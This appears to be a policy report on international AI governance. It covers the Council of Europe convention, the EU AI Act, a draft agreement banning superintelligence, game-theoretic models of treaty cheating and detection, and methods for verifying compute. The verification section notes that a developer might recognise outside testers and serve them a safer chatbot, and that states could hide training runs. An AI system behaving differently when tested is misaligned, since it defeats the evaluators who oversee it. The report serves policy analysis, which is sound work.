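The convention contains a weak version of the rule that no developer should release a risky model without outside testing. Parties must adopt measures that require testing before first use "where appropriate". The text doesn't require an outside tester or set a level of risk that would block release. Each party must also assess for itself whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban.

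The parties mostly monitor themselves. Each must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes amicably, but it is not a court and cannot impose penalties. Parties in dispute must negotiate or find another peaceful means that both accept. The only permitted reservation concerns the division of powers in federal states. Any party can leave with a little over three months' notice, without giving a reason.

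In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, doing so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of at least three months, so it could not enter into force before February 2027.

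China did not take part in the drafting, so it can join only by invitation. Once the convention is in force, the Council's Committee of Ministers may invite other states, but this requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Because the preamble condemns AI used for "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship", China seems unlikely to be invited, or to accept if it were.

Some of the delay may be ordinary bureaucracy. Portfolio mentions parliamentary votes, consultation between ministries and legal review, and notes that the EU could move first because it already had a detailed law. It also suggests a political reason. Once the convention is in force, the Conference of the Parties will start to shape common expectations about what the text means, and governments may not want that while their competitors have no similar duties. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at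 a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect anyway. So governments are hesitating over a treaty that would require fairly little of them, and they would presumably resist a stricter one more.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign companies

The EU's AI Act binds companies outside Europe without a treaty, because it applies to any provider that places an AI model on the EU market. A Chinese or American company that offers a general-purpose model in France has the same basic duties as a French one. Both must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it to deal with regulators.

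The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These providers must test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025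 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act constrains Chinese developers less than this list suggests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold for the Act's presumption of systemic risk. R1 is also an open-weight model, and the Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative, unless the model carries systemic risk. If the Commission ordered the withdrawal of an open-weight model, it could not retrieve the copies that people had already downloaded.

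The other difficulty is that a regulator's power to shut a foreign company out of its market is a strong threat only if the company wants to sell there. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek under a different European law in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

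The Act also excludes military, defence and national security uses, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. It can change how a Chinese company behaves towards European customers, but it places no obligations on the Chinese state and would not cover a model that a laboratory kept for its own government.

### How a technical standard becomes obligatory

Technical standards can bind companies even more indirectly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary standards through a joint committee on AI, in which the American and Chinese national bodies both take part. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work, for instance by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and keeping records. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation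 meets the standard.

The simplest way to make such a standard obligatory is through procurement. A government or large company can refuse to buy from suppliers without a certificate, which leaves developers that want the contract little choice. Legislators can also refer to a standard in a statute. The EU uses a milder version of this. A company that follows a European standard officially recognised for the AI Act is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, while a company that uses another method has to show that it is good enough.

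Trade law also puts pressure on governments to follow international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds the United States, China and the EU. A member that regulates the characteristics of a product must use relevant international standards as a basis, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim. A regulation that follows such a standard for a recognised purpose, such as safety, is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2002, Peru won a case against the EU under the first rule, because the EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, contrary to an international food standard.

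The agreement limits how countries may regulate AI but doesn't require them to, and it lists national security among the legitimate reasons for a rule. It covers goods, and lawyers can argue over whether a model that customers use over the internet is a good or a service.

The content of the standards is a bigger limitation, because a developer could earn a certificate for careful management and still release a model that helps people make weapons. But if engineers from several countries agreed on how to run and report a test for that danger, governments could later write the same test into a treaty. Chinese and American experts can do some of this preparatory work without their governments agreeing on a limit.

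### The American objection

The US government objects to global governance of AI, not just to the details of these instruments. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. The American delegate who opposed the UN's scientific panel the following February made a similar point.

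In September 2026, President Trump objected to slowing AI development at all. The commentator Alberto quotes him in the newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A treaty between Washington and Beijing with no central agency might satisfy Kratsios, but it would not satisfy Trump, who sees any limit on speed as a way of losing.

European politicians are more willing. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 to call for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution is not binding, and the EU lacks most of the computing power that such an agreement would need to cover.

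### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most complete proposal for a binding rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation which has long argued that AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the institute published a draft agreement to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last, possibly for decades, until developers could build superintelligence safely.

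The draft's first limit is on training. The table compares its thresholds with those in the EU AI Act and the Commission's guidelines on the Act.

| Compute used in training | Draft agreement | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Normally no duties |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Basic duties, generally from 10²³ |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited | Basic duties |
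| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited | Presumption of systemic risk, with heavier duties |

The ban would start below the amount of training used for models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be worse than setting it too low.

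The second group of provisions concerns chips. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take roughly two to four years, depending on the numerical precision, to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit would make a forbidden run slow but not impossible. The draft would not rely on owners to declare their chips voluntarily, because some would refuse, and the US and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

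The most contentious provision restricts research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would take only 10²² FLOP, the point below which no approval is needed, after a little over four years. Because a limit on compute alone would gradually stop working, the draft would also prohibit some research on more capable general models and on methods that could defeat verification. It would still allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

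An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Keeping the council small would make it easier to change a threshold quickly, but it would also leave most countries under rules written by two rivals. Scher and colleagues still expect nearly all of those countries to join, given the influence of both powers and benefits such as access to AI infrastructure. The draft provides for sanctions and stronger measures against states that build superintelligence anyway.

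Withdrawal would be especially dangerous under this agreement because the draft keeps the chips in existence so that people can still use present-day AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a state that abandoned the rules might move quickly, before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, starting again might take a decade or more, but the world would lose most of the benefits of AI in the meantime. The conditions for ending the restrictions by agreement are also vague. They might include years of success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and a scientific consensus that the methods work.

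The case for such an agreement depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify it. They acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, risking leaks of secrets through inspections, and creating powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. Someone who thinks the risk is far below 10% could reasonably reject the agreement. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept one, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

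### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's three steps

The proposals that won industry support in 2026 were much milder. A July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for tools to help the world "pace" AI development. It warned especially of AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them (Fortune, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with the support of a third party.

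Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and he set out three steps.

The first step is for each frontier developer to admit a permanent team of outside evaluators with access like that of employees. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would report incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

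In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which Amodei expected to be considerably harder, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China would thus be asked to show restraint while other countries tried to keep it behind, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times attacked the plan on those grounds.

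The steps are in order of difficulty, and only the first is backed by firm promises. Embedded evaluators would see what companies do not publish, but a company that invites them in can also ask them to leave, unless a law or contract prevents it. In November, Amodei (2026) discussed principles for legislation, and steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

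### Do soft rules lead to hard ones or delay them?

Amodei argues that companies should start by agreeing on voluntary standards while legislators work, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. The older proposal *Coordinated Pausing* describes how such an arrangement could become more binding. Developers would test their models and pause if they found dangerous capabilities. In the weakest version, only public pressure would hold them to this. In stronger versions, they would agree collectively to pause, or share a single auditor. In the strongest, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

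Something similar has happened within the United States, where California and New York law now require safety frameworks, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. Companies that had already written one had less reason to fight the requirement. In its statement on the 2025 Paris summit, Anthropic had welcomed the companies' commitments but said governments needed to enforce transparency about them.

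The opposite argument is that a promise relieves the pressure for a law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may sincerely want rules and still prefer ones that suit it. Governments can also use soft commitments to relieve pressure for a law, as when they take credit for signing the Council of Europe convention but don't ratify it.

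The evidence is mixed on whether soft measures delay binding ones. Three years after companies made the White House commitments as a stopgap until regulation, the federal framework for testing frontier models was still voluntary. The annual exchange of information under the Biological Weapons Convention has gone on for about four decades without leading to inspections. But it is hard to show that the soft measure caused the delay in either case. The United States rejected the inspection protocol for its own reasons, and Congress might have passed nothing even without the voluntary commitments.

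A binding rule can also come before a voluntary one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the White House commitments, and the voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act came afterwards. The EU had a legislature that could act without the companies' consent, as did California and New York. No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so success within one jurisdiction is weak evidence that voluntary promises between rival states will become binding.

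The most useful soft measures between those two countries are probably those that a later treaty would need anyway, such as agreed tests, evaluators who have worked inside laboratories and a reliable count of chips. Another joint declaration of principles would add little. Agreed tests could at least be ready if a serious accident, or a change of leadership in either capital, made a treaty possible. But Scher and colleagues warn that waiting would make a treaty harder to verify, because AI chips are spreading and each improvement in algorithms means inspectors would have to find smaller amounts of compute.

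## Why would a state keep an agreement that it could break?

No court could force the United States or China to obey an AI treaty, so the treaty would last only if both governments preferred keeping it to breaking it. Political scientists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. They disagree about how much the threat of retaliation matters. Some think governments usually intend to keep their treaties and fail mainly through confusion or weakness. Others think treaties look successful because governments rarely promise anything difficult.

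### Accidental and deliberate breaches

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues, more optimistically, that governments usually have some reason to keep a treaty because they negotiated it to suit their interests. Once it is in force, officials follow it by default, because reconsidering every rule takes time and anyone who proposes an open violation has to win over colleagues. When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes first look for an explanation in ambiguous text, a lack of means to comply, or changes that take years. For example, four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it covers. Most of those that had not were developing countries without the necessary expertise.

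An AI treaty would face the same difficulties. Governments could disagree in good faith about what counts as a new model or an outside test. They would also have to control private companies, which even capable states find hard. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two countries with strong reasons to stop such exports. So finding smuggled AI chips in China or an unreported training run in California would not alone prove that the country's government had ordered it.

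Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. They treat a tendency to comply as a useful working assumption, and they accept that some breaches are deliberate. The clearest Soviet case was a radar built near Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, but this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. Soviet officials said for years that it tracked objects in space, then acknowledged the breach and agreed to remove it. The United States also tested limits by putting opaque shelters over missile silos during construction, although the two sides had promised not to hide such things from each other's satellites.

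Neither breach ended the treaties. Washington linked the radar to progress on later agreements and never seriously tried to withdraw. Chayes and Chayes conclude that governments will tolerate marginal violations if the main bargain survives, much as the police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. The United States could tolerate the radar because one radar alone did not give the Soviet Union a working missile defence. If a single secret project could produce a far more capable AI model than anyone else had, a government might not be able to tolerate even the first serious breach.

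### Treaties that require little

Compliance rates may also be high because governments choose which treaties to sign and avoid those they expect to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. They therefore ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

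Several famous arms control agreements were shallow by this test. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The later START agreement was much deeper and cut warheads by about 40%. But Downs and colleagues hesitate to count it as a success for treaties without enforcement, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons had collapsed.

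They use a model of tariffs to show why the depth of an agreement matters. Without an agreement, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more, for a while, if it keeps its tariff high while the other cuts. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut. Even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, and other policies may have a different limit.

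The naval treaty the great powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s was unusually ambitious, and its parties broke it often. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers were nearly 36,000 tons, though the limit was 33,000. Ambiguity cannot explain these breaches, because the limits were set in tons, even though some of the treaty's other terms were vague.

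Rules against oil pollution show how a change in design can improve compliance. Until 1978, an international limit on the oil that tankers discharged at sea had little success, and ships exceeded it by three to thirty times or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rule made violations easier to punish and also easier to detect, since an inspector can find a missing tank more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. AI negotiators could make violations easier to detect by regulating chips and data centres, which inspectors can see, instead of what researchers intend. Punishment is harder to copy, because no outside authority can penalize a great power as easily as a port can detain a ship.

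The argument also implies that Washington and Beijing could learn only a limited amount from an easy first agreement. Suppose they promised to warn each other of serious AI accidents and kept the promise for five years. That would be useful, but it would be weak evidence that either would keep a limit on training its best models.

### Do treaties change states or attract the willing ones?

Even a demanding treaty that every member keeps may not have changed any state's behavior, if only states that already meant to comply joined it. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tests this with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which states promise not to restrict payments for trade and similar transactions. Between 1967 and 1997, states that had accepted the article imposed restrictions in about 26% of the yearly observations, compared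 with about 76% for states that had not.

The change came too early to be an effect of accepting the article. The share of states with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before a typical state accepted it. The Fund usually pressed governments to lift their restrictions first and take on the legal obligation afterwards. Von Stein used a statistical model to allow for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and concluded that the obligation had little effect of its own.

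Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that the governments that sign a treaty are those that expect to comply, but signing can also change how they behave. Because they have staked their reputation, they try harder than others to keep the promise when a crisis tempts them to break it. A government might also reform before signing to make sure it can keep the commitment, in which case some of the change before signing is an effect of the treaty.

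The two sides also disagree about how much the commitment reduces restrictions. Simmons had earlier estimated that it made them up to 27 percentage points less likely, and Simmons and Hopkins put von Stein's equivalent figure at 13. They trace most of the gap to technical choices, especially how each study handled the time since a state's last restriction. They also argue that von Stein's method is unreliable, because one of her variables predicts almost perfectly which states have signed. When they compared similar signatories and non-signatories, their estimate was close to the original 27.

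The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, and applying either figure to AI would be risky. When a government restricts payments, traders notice quickly and may take their business elsewhere. A secret training run might not become known for months, if ever, so the government would have less reason to worry about its reputation.

A treaty that mainly attracts states already willing to comply can still be valuable if it helps a government learn which states it can trust. For that, membership has to require something that a state planning to cheat would not want to accept. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so it required nothing of that kind from the Soviet Union. A state that let inspectors into its data centres would give much better evidence of its intentions than one that only signed.

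### Which game are the two powers playing?

Game theorists distinguish two similar-looking situations in which two states would be better off if both held back than if both raced. The situations differ in what each state would do if it were sure the other was holding back.

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each state would cheat, because cheating is the better choice whatever the other does. Each state's best outcome is a secret lead, followed by mutual restraint, and its worst is to hold back while the other races.

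In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag to a hare, so neither wants to cheat a reliable partner. But a hunter who doubts that the other will cooperate will go after a hare instead. Two states in this position could end up racing even though neither wanted to, because each feared the other would.

Which game describes AI depends largely on what governments believe about the technology.

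| What a government believes | Its preferences | What could support an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The first country to build much more advanced AI gains a large advantage and can control it | A secret lead, then mutual restraint, then a race (prisoner's dilemma) | A high chance of catching cheats, and a costly response |
| Such AI would probably harm the country that built it too | Mutual restraint, then a secret lead or a race (stag hunt) | Good evidence that the other side is holding back |
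| It would win an open race, and safely | A race before mutual restraint | Nothing, unless its beliefs or prospects change |

A government can take the danger of a secret AI project quite seriously and still want to cheat, though a strong enough belief in the danger can change its choice. Suppose, using invented values, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to a government, a successful secret project is worth 20, and a project that ends in catastrophe is worth −100. If the government puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the project is worth 14 on average, and cheating is tempting. If it puts the chance above about 14%, the project is worth less than 3, and the government would prefer restraint as long as it trusted the other side.

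Even if both states agreed about the danger, they would still need checks. Suppose that in a stag hunt, both holding back is worth 3 to each state, racing while the other holds back is worth 2, both racing is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. A state should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If holding back alone is worth −5, because the other state could use its lead to coerce it, the required confidence rises to about 86%.

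The two governments might also hold different beliefs, and neither can be sure what the other believes. An American official who feared losing control of AI could still suspect that Chinese leaders did not, and a Chinese official could just as easily suspect the same of American leaders. Observers cannot tell which game each government believes it is in by watching who stops first, because nobody wants to stop alone in either game. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge is consistent with both games.

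The option in the third row of the table has supporters in Washington. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that an international agreement might be unnecessary for a time if the United States kept its lead through chip export controls and very strong security for its models. The United States could then restrain the leading developers with domestic law. This would work only if the lead lasted and the United States restrained itself, and China would have a strong reason to try to close the gap.

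### How likely must detection be?

The prisoner's dilemma is the harder case, but states face it repeatedly, and a state that cheats can lose the benefits of later cooperation. Xinyuan Dai notes that this repeated version has shaped most work on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In that work, an institution helps by showing who is complying, so that states can reward or punish one another.

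Suppose the other side complies until it detects cheating, and then the agreement collapses for good. Five quantities matter:

- R is what a state gets in each period, say a year, when both comply.
- T is what it gets in a period when it cheats and the other complies.
- P is what it gets in each period after the agreement collapses.
- d is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.
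- q is the chance that the other side detects cheating in any one period.

A state that cheats for one period gains T − R at once. With probability q it is caught, and from the next period on it gets P instead of R. The loss of R − P in every later period is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today, because each further period counts for d times the one before. Complying pays if the immediate gain is no larger than the expected loss:

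T − R ≤ q × d(R − P)/(1 − d)

Rearranging gives the lowest chance of detection that makes complying worthwhile:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

A state that planned to cheat in every period until someone caught it would face the same threshold.

Suppose R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9. If cheating brings a modest gain, with T = 5, a detection chance of about 11% per period is enough to deter it. At that rate, a cheating programme that ran for ten periods would have about a 69% chance of being caught at some point. If T = 20, the detection chance must be about 94% per period. Above T = 21, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because the state would gain more from one period of cheating than it would lose afterwards.

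The weight on the future matters just as much. With T = 5 again but d = 0.5, q must be 100%. A government might discount the future this heavily because its leaders expect to lose office, or because they think AI will soon decide the contest between the two countries. Faster inspections would help. If the other side can detect a breach and respond within a month instead of a year, the cheating state benefits for less time and discounts the consequences less.

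### When a lead cannot be reversed

The calculation assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Some people expect that sufficiently advanced AI would give its owner a decisive military or economic lead, or speed up the owner's research so much that nobody could catch up. If so, a state that cheated successfully would have little to fear from the end of the agreement.

The model needs only a small change to show this. Let one undetected period of cheating secure the payoff T for ever, while a cheat who is caught gets T for one period and P afterwards. Complying now pays only if

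q ≥ (T − R) / (d(T − P))

With T = 5 and d = 0.9, the required chance of detection rises from 11% to about 56%. With T = 20, it rises from 94% to over 99%.

Patience also helps much less if the lead is permanent. In the original model, raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the threshold for T = 5 from 11% to 1%, because a patient government cares more about the long punishment. With a permanent lead, the same increase only lowers the threshold from 56% to about 51%, because the prize lasts as long as the punishment. Arms control between rivals has usually relied on the belief that cheating could be caught and matched in time. A government that no longer believed this would have to stop its rival's forbidden project before it succeeded.

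Nobody knows whether AI can give a state a decisive lead. A rival might steal the model, copy the method or catch up with more computing power. But a government decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate of that lead, so a mistaken belief that it would be decisive would weaken an agreement as much as a correct one.

### What the model leaves out

The payoffs above ignore the danger of the technology itself. If an accident with a secret model would also hurt the cheat, T is lower than assumed, and a smaller chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. A shared danger can also push P, the payoff after the agreement collapses, below 1, because both sides would then be racing. A lower P strengthens deterrence, but it could also make the victim reluctant to end the agreement over a small breach.

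Inspectors also make mistakes. If the other side wrongly concluded in 5% of periods that a compliant state had cheated, an agreement that ended at the first alarm would have about a 40% chance of collapsing within ten periods, even if both states kept it. Complying would also become less attractive, because a state could be punished anyway. With T = 5 and d = 0.9, the required chance of detecting real cheating would roughly double, to 21%. The risk of false alarms is a good reason to begin with the questions and consultations that Chayes and Chayes favour, even if deliberate cheats must eventually face a penalty. These consultations would have to be short, because a cheating state could use the delay to finish what it had started.

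Treating each state as one person with one set of payoffs leaves out domestic politics. American officials knew or suspected that Japan was breaking the Washington naval treaty, but domestic politics discouraged them from responding. Downs and colleagues think trade negotiators deliberately choose weak penalties, because political leaders expect to want to break the rules one day to please an industry. Leaders of countries with large AI companies might do the same. But a treaty also gives officials who favour restraint an argument they would otherwise lack. The Reagan administration wanted to develop space-based missile defences but, under pressure from Congress, set up a legal unit to check each test against the treaty with Moscow. The unit's rules were secret, so the Soviet Union could not confirm that the tests complied.

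Formal work on AI races has mostly examined competition without an agreement. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that could move faster by taking less care over safety. The danger grew as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners. This suggests a risk if inspections revealed that the two sides were nearly level and the agreement then collapsed. It doesn't show that inspections would be harmful, since the model has no treaty to verify.

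### Why a long future can delay an agreement

The repeated game starts after states have agreed on terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, adds the earlier stage, in which they bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt. The more states care about the future, the easier a deal is to enforce, because they have more to lose by breaking it. But the deal's future effects also matter more to them, so each state has more reason to hold out for better terms. Fearon argues that this may explain some of the costly standoffs in trade and arms control talks.

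A limit on compute would invite this kind of standoff. The United States, which has far more computing power for AI than China, might want to freeze each country's share, while China might insist on equal ceilings. If both expected the deal to last for decades, neither would want to give way, even if both preferred either version to a race. If talks were slow, the two governments might be bargaining hard because they expected an agreement to work, so the delay would not prove that they thought it impossible to enforce.

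A shorter-term agreement with regular renegotiation would lower the stakes and might be easier to conclude. But each side would have less to lose by cheating near its end, which brings back the enforcement problem. AI also keeps changing during negotiations. A government that expects to be stronger next year has a reason to wait, while one that expects to be weaker will doubt that its rival will respect today's terms later.

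### When inspection reveals too much

Governments often refuse the extra inspections that would raise q and might solve most of these problems. Coe and Vaynman (2020) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information may help a rival attack or overtake it. If no arrangement can show compliance without giving the rival that help, states keep arming even though both would save money by stopping. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after 1991.

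Reluctance to admit inspectors is poor evidence that a government plans to cheat. The United States had long insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. But when the Soviets agreed to almost unlimited on-site inspection in 1987, Chayes and Chayes report, the United States backed away from its own demand.

Suppose, in the detection model, that inspections expose secrets and so lower each state's payoff by 1 per period, whether or not it cheats. The immediate gain from cheating is unchanged, but the agreement is now worth only 2 per period, against 1 after a collapse, so each state has half as much to lose. With T = 5 and d = 0.9, the required chance of detection doubles from 11% to about 22%. If the exposure lowers the payoff by 2 per period, the agreement is worth no more than its collapse, and even certain detection will not make a state keep it. More intrusive inspections therefore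 help only if they raise the chance of detection by more than they raise the required chance.

AI makes this trade-off unusually severe in one respect, because a model is a file that an inspector could copy, while an arms inspector cannot take a missile home. Baker and colleagues describe much of verification as establishing which models, data and code a developer used, and these are what a rival would most like to steal. The locations of data centres are also sensitive, because an enemy could use them to plan bombing or sabotage. The country with the better models would risk losing more secrets, while the weaker one might fear revealing how far behind it was.

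On the other hand, a computer can sometimes check a fact without showing anyone the underlying data. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would report only their general location, and secure processors that would run a test on a model without either government seeing the other's secrets. If such devices worked, they would make violations easier to detect with little risk to security. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist tampering by a well-resourced state. They suggest that governments could make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more physical access, the concession rivals have the most reason to refuse.

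## How could one state check another's AI development?

No single method could show a government where a rival's AI chips are, what they have computed and whether the resulting models are safe, so inspectors would have to combine several. Arms inspectors have used some methods, such as satellite images and site visits, for decades. Others, mostly those that would reveal the fewest secrets, exist only as designs or as laboratory tests on one chip.

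### What inspectors would need to find out

Different rules need different evidence. To check a rule on who may hold AI chips, inspectors have to count the chips and confirm that they stay where their owners say they are. A limit on training requires evidence of how many operations those chips performed for one model, perhaps at several sites over several months. For a rule on testing before release, inspectors must confirm that the released model is the one that was tested. They must keep checking a rule on deployed models, such as a duty to block requests for help with weapons, for as long as people use the model, because the developer could remove the block the day after an inspection.

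Inspectors could test a company's public chatbot without anyone's permission. But Baker and colleagues point out that this would miss models that a state uses privately, for example in cyber attacks. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers and give them a safer version of the chatbot.

Baker and colleagues reduce the problem to checking two claims, that all declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. A developer can make the first claim false by lying about what it ran, or by honestly declaring something forbidden and hoping that nobody notices. It can make the second false by running undeclared work on chips that inspectors know about, or on chips that they don't. Because a developer needs only one of these gaps to cheat, the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

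### Why most proposals track chips

Chips are easier to monitor than the other things a developer needs. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has too many other uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that governments can restrict access to advanced chips and measure how much computing those chips do.

The supply chain is also unusually narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore watch new chips at a handful of sites.

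Tracking AI chips may become a less useful way to monitor AI development. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training. Ansari takes seriously the sceptical view that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require control over far too many computers.

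### Declarations and chip registers

Verification would start with what each side reports about itself. Baker and colleagues propose that organisations with large clusters of chips declare what they own and how they use it. A full declaration of use would cover model weights, training data and code.

To protect these secrets, the developer could keep the files and give inspectors a hash of each one, a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, but if the developer later changed the file, the hash would no longer match. The hash commits the developer to one account, which inspectors can then test, but it does not prove that the declaration is true.

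A chip register would track who owns each chip. Each chip would have its own identity number, and inspectors would check random samples at points from manufacture to disposal. New chips would be easier to register than those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, though not necessarily to a building. A register would reveal the sensitive locations of data centres, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where they based their nuclear weapons.

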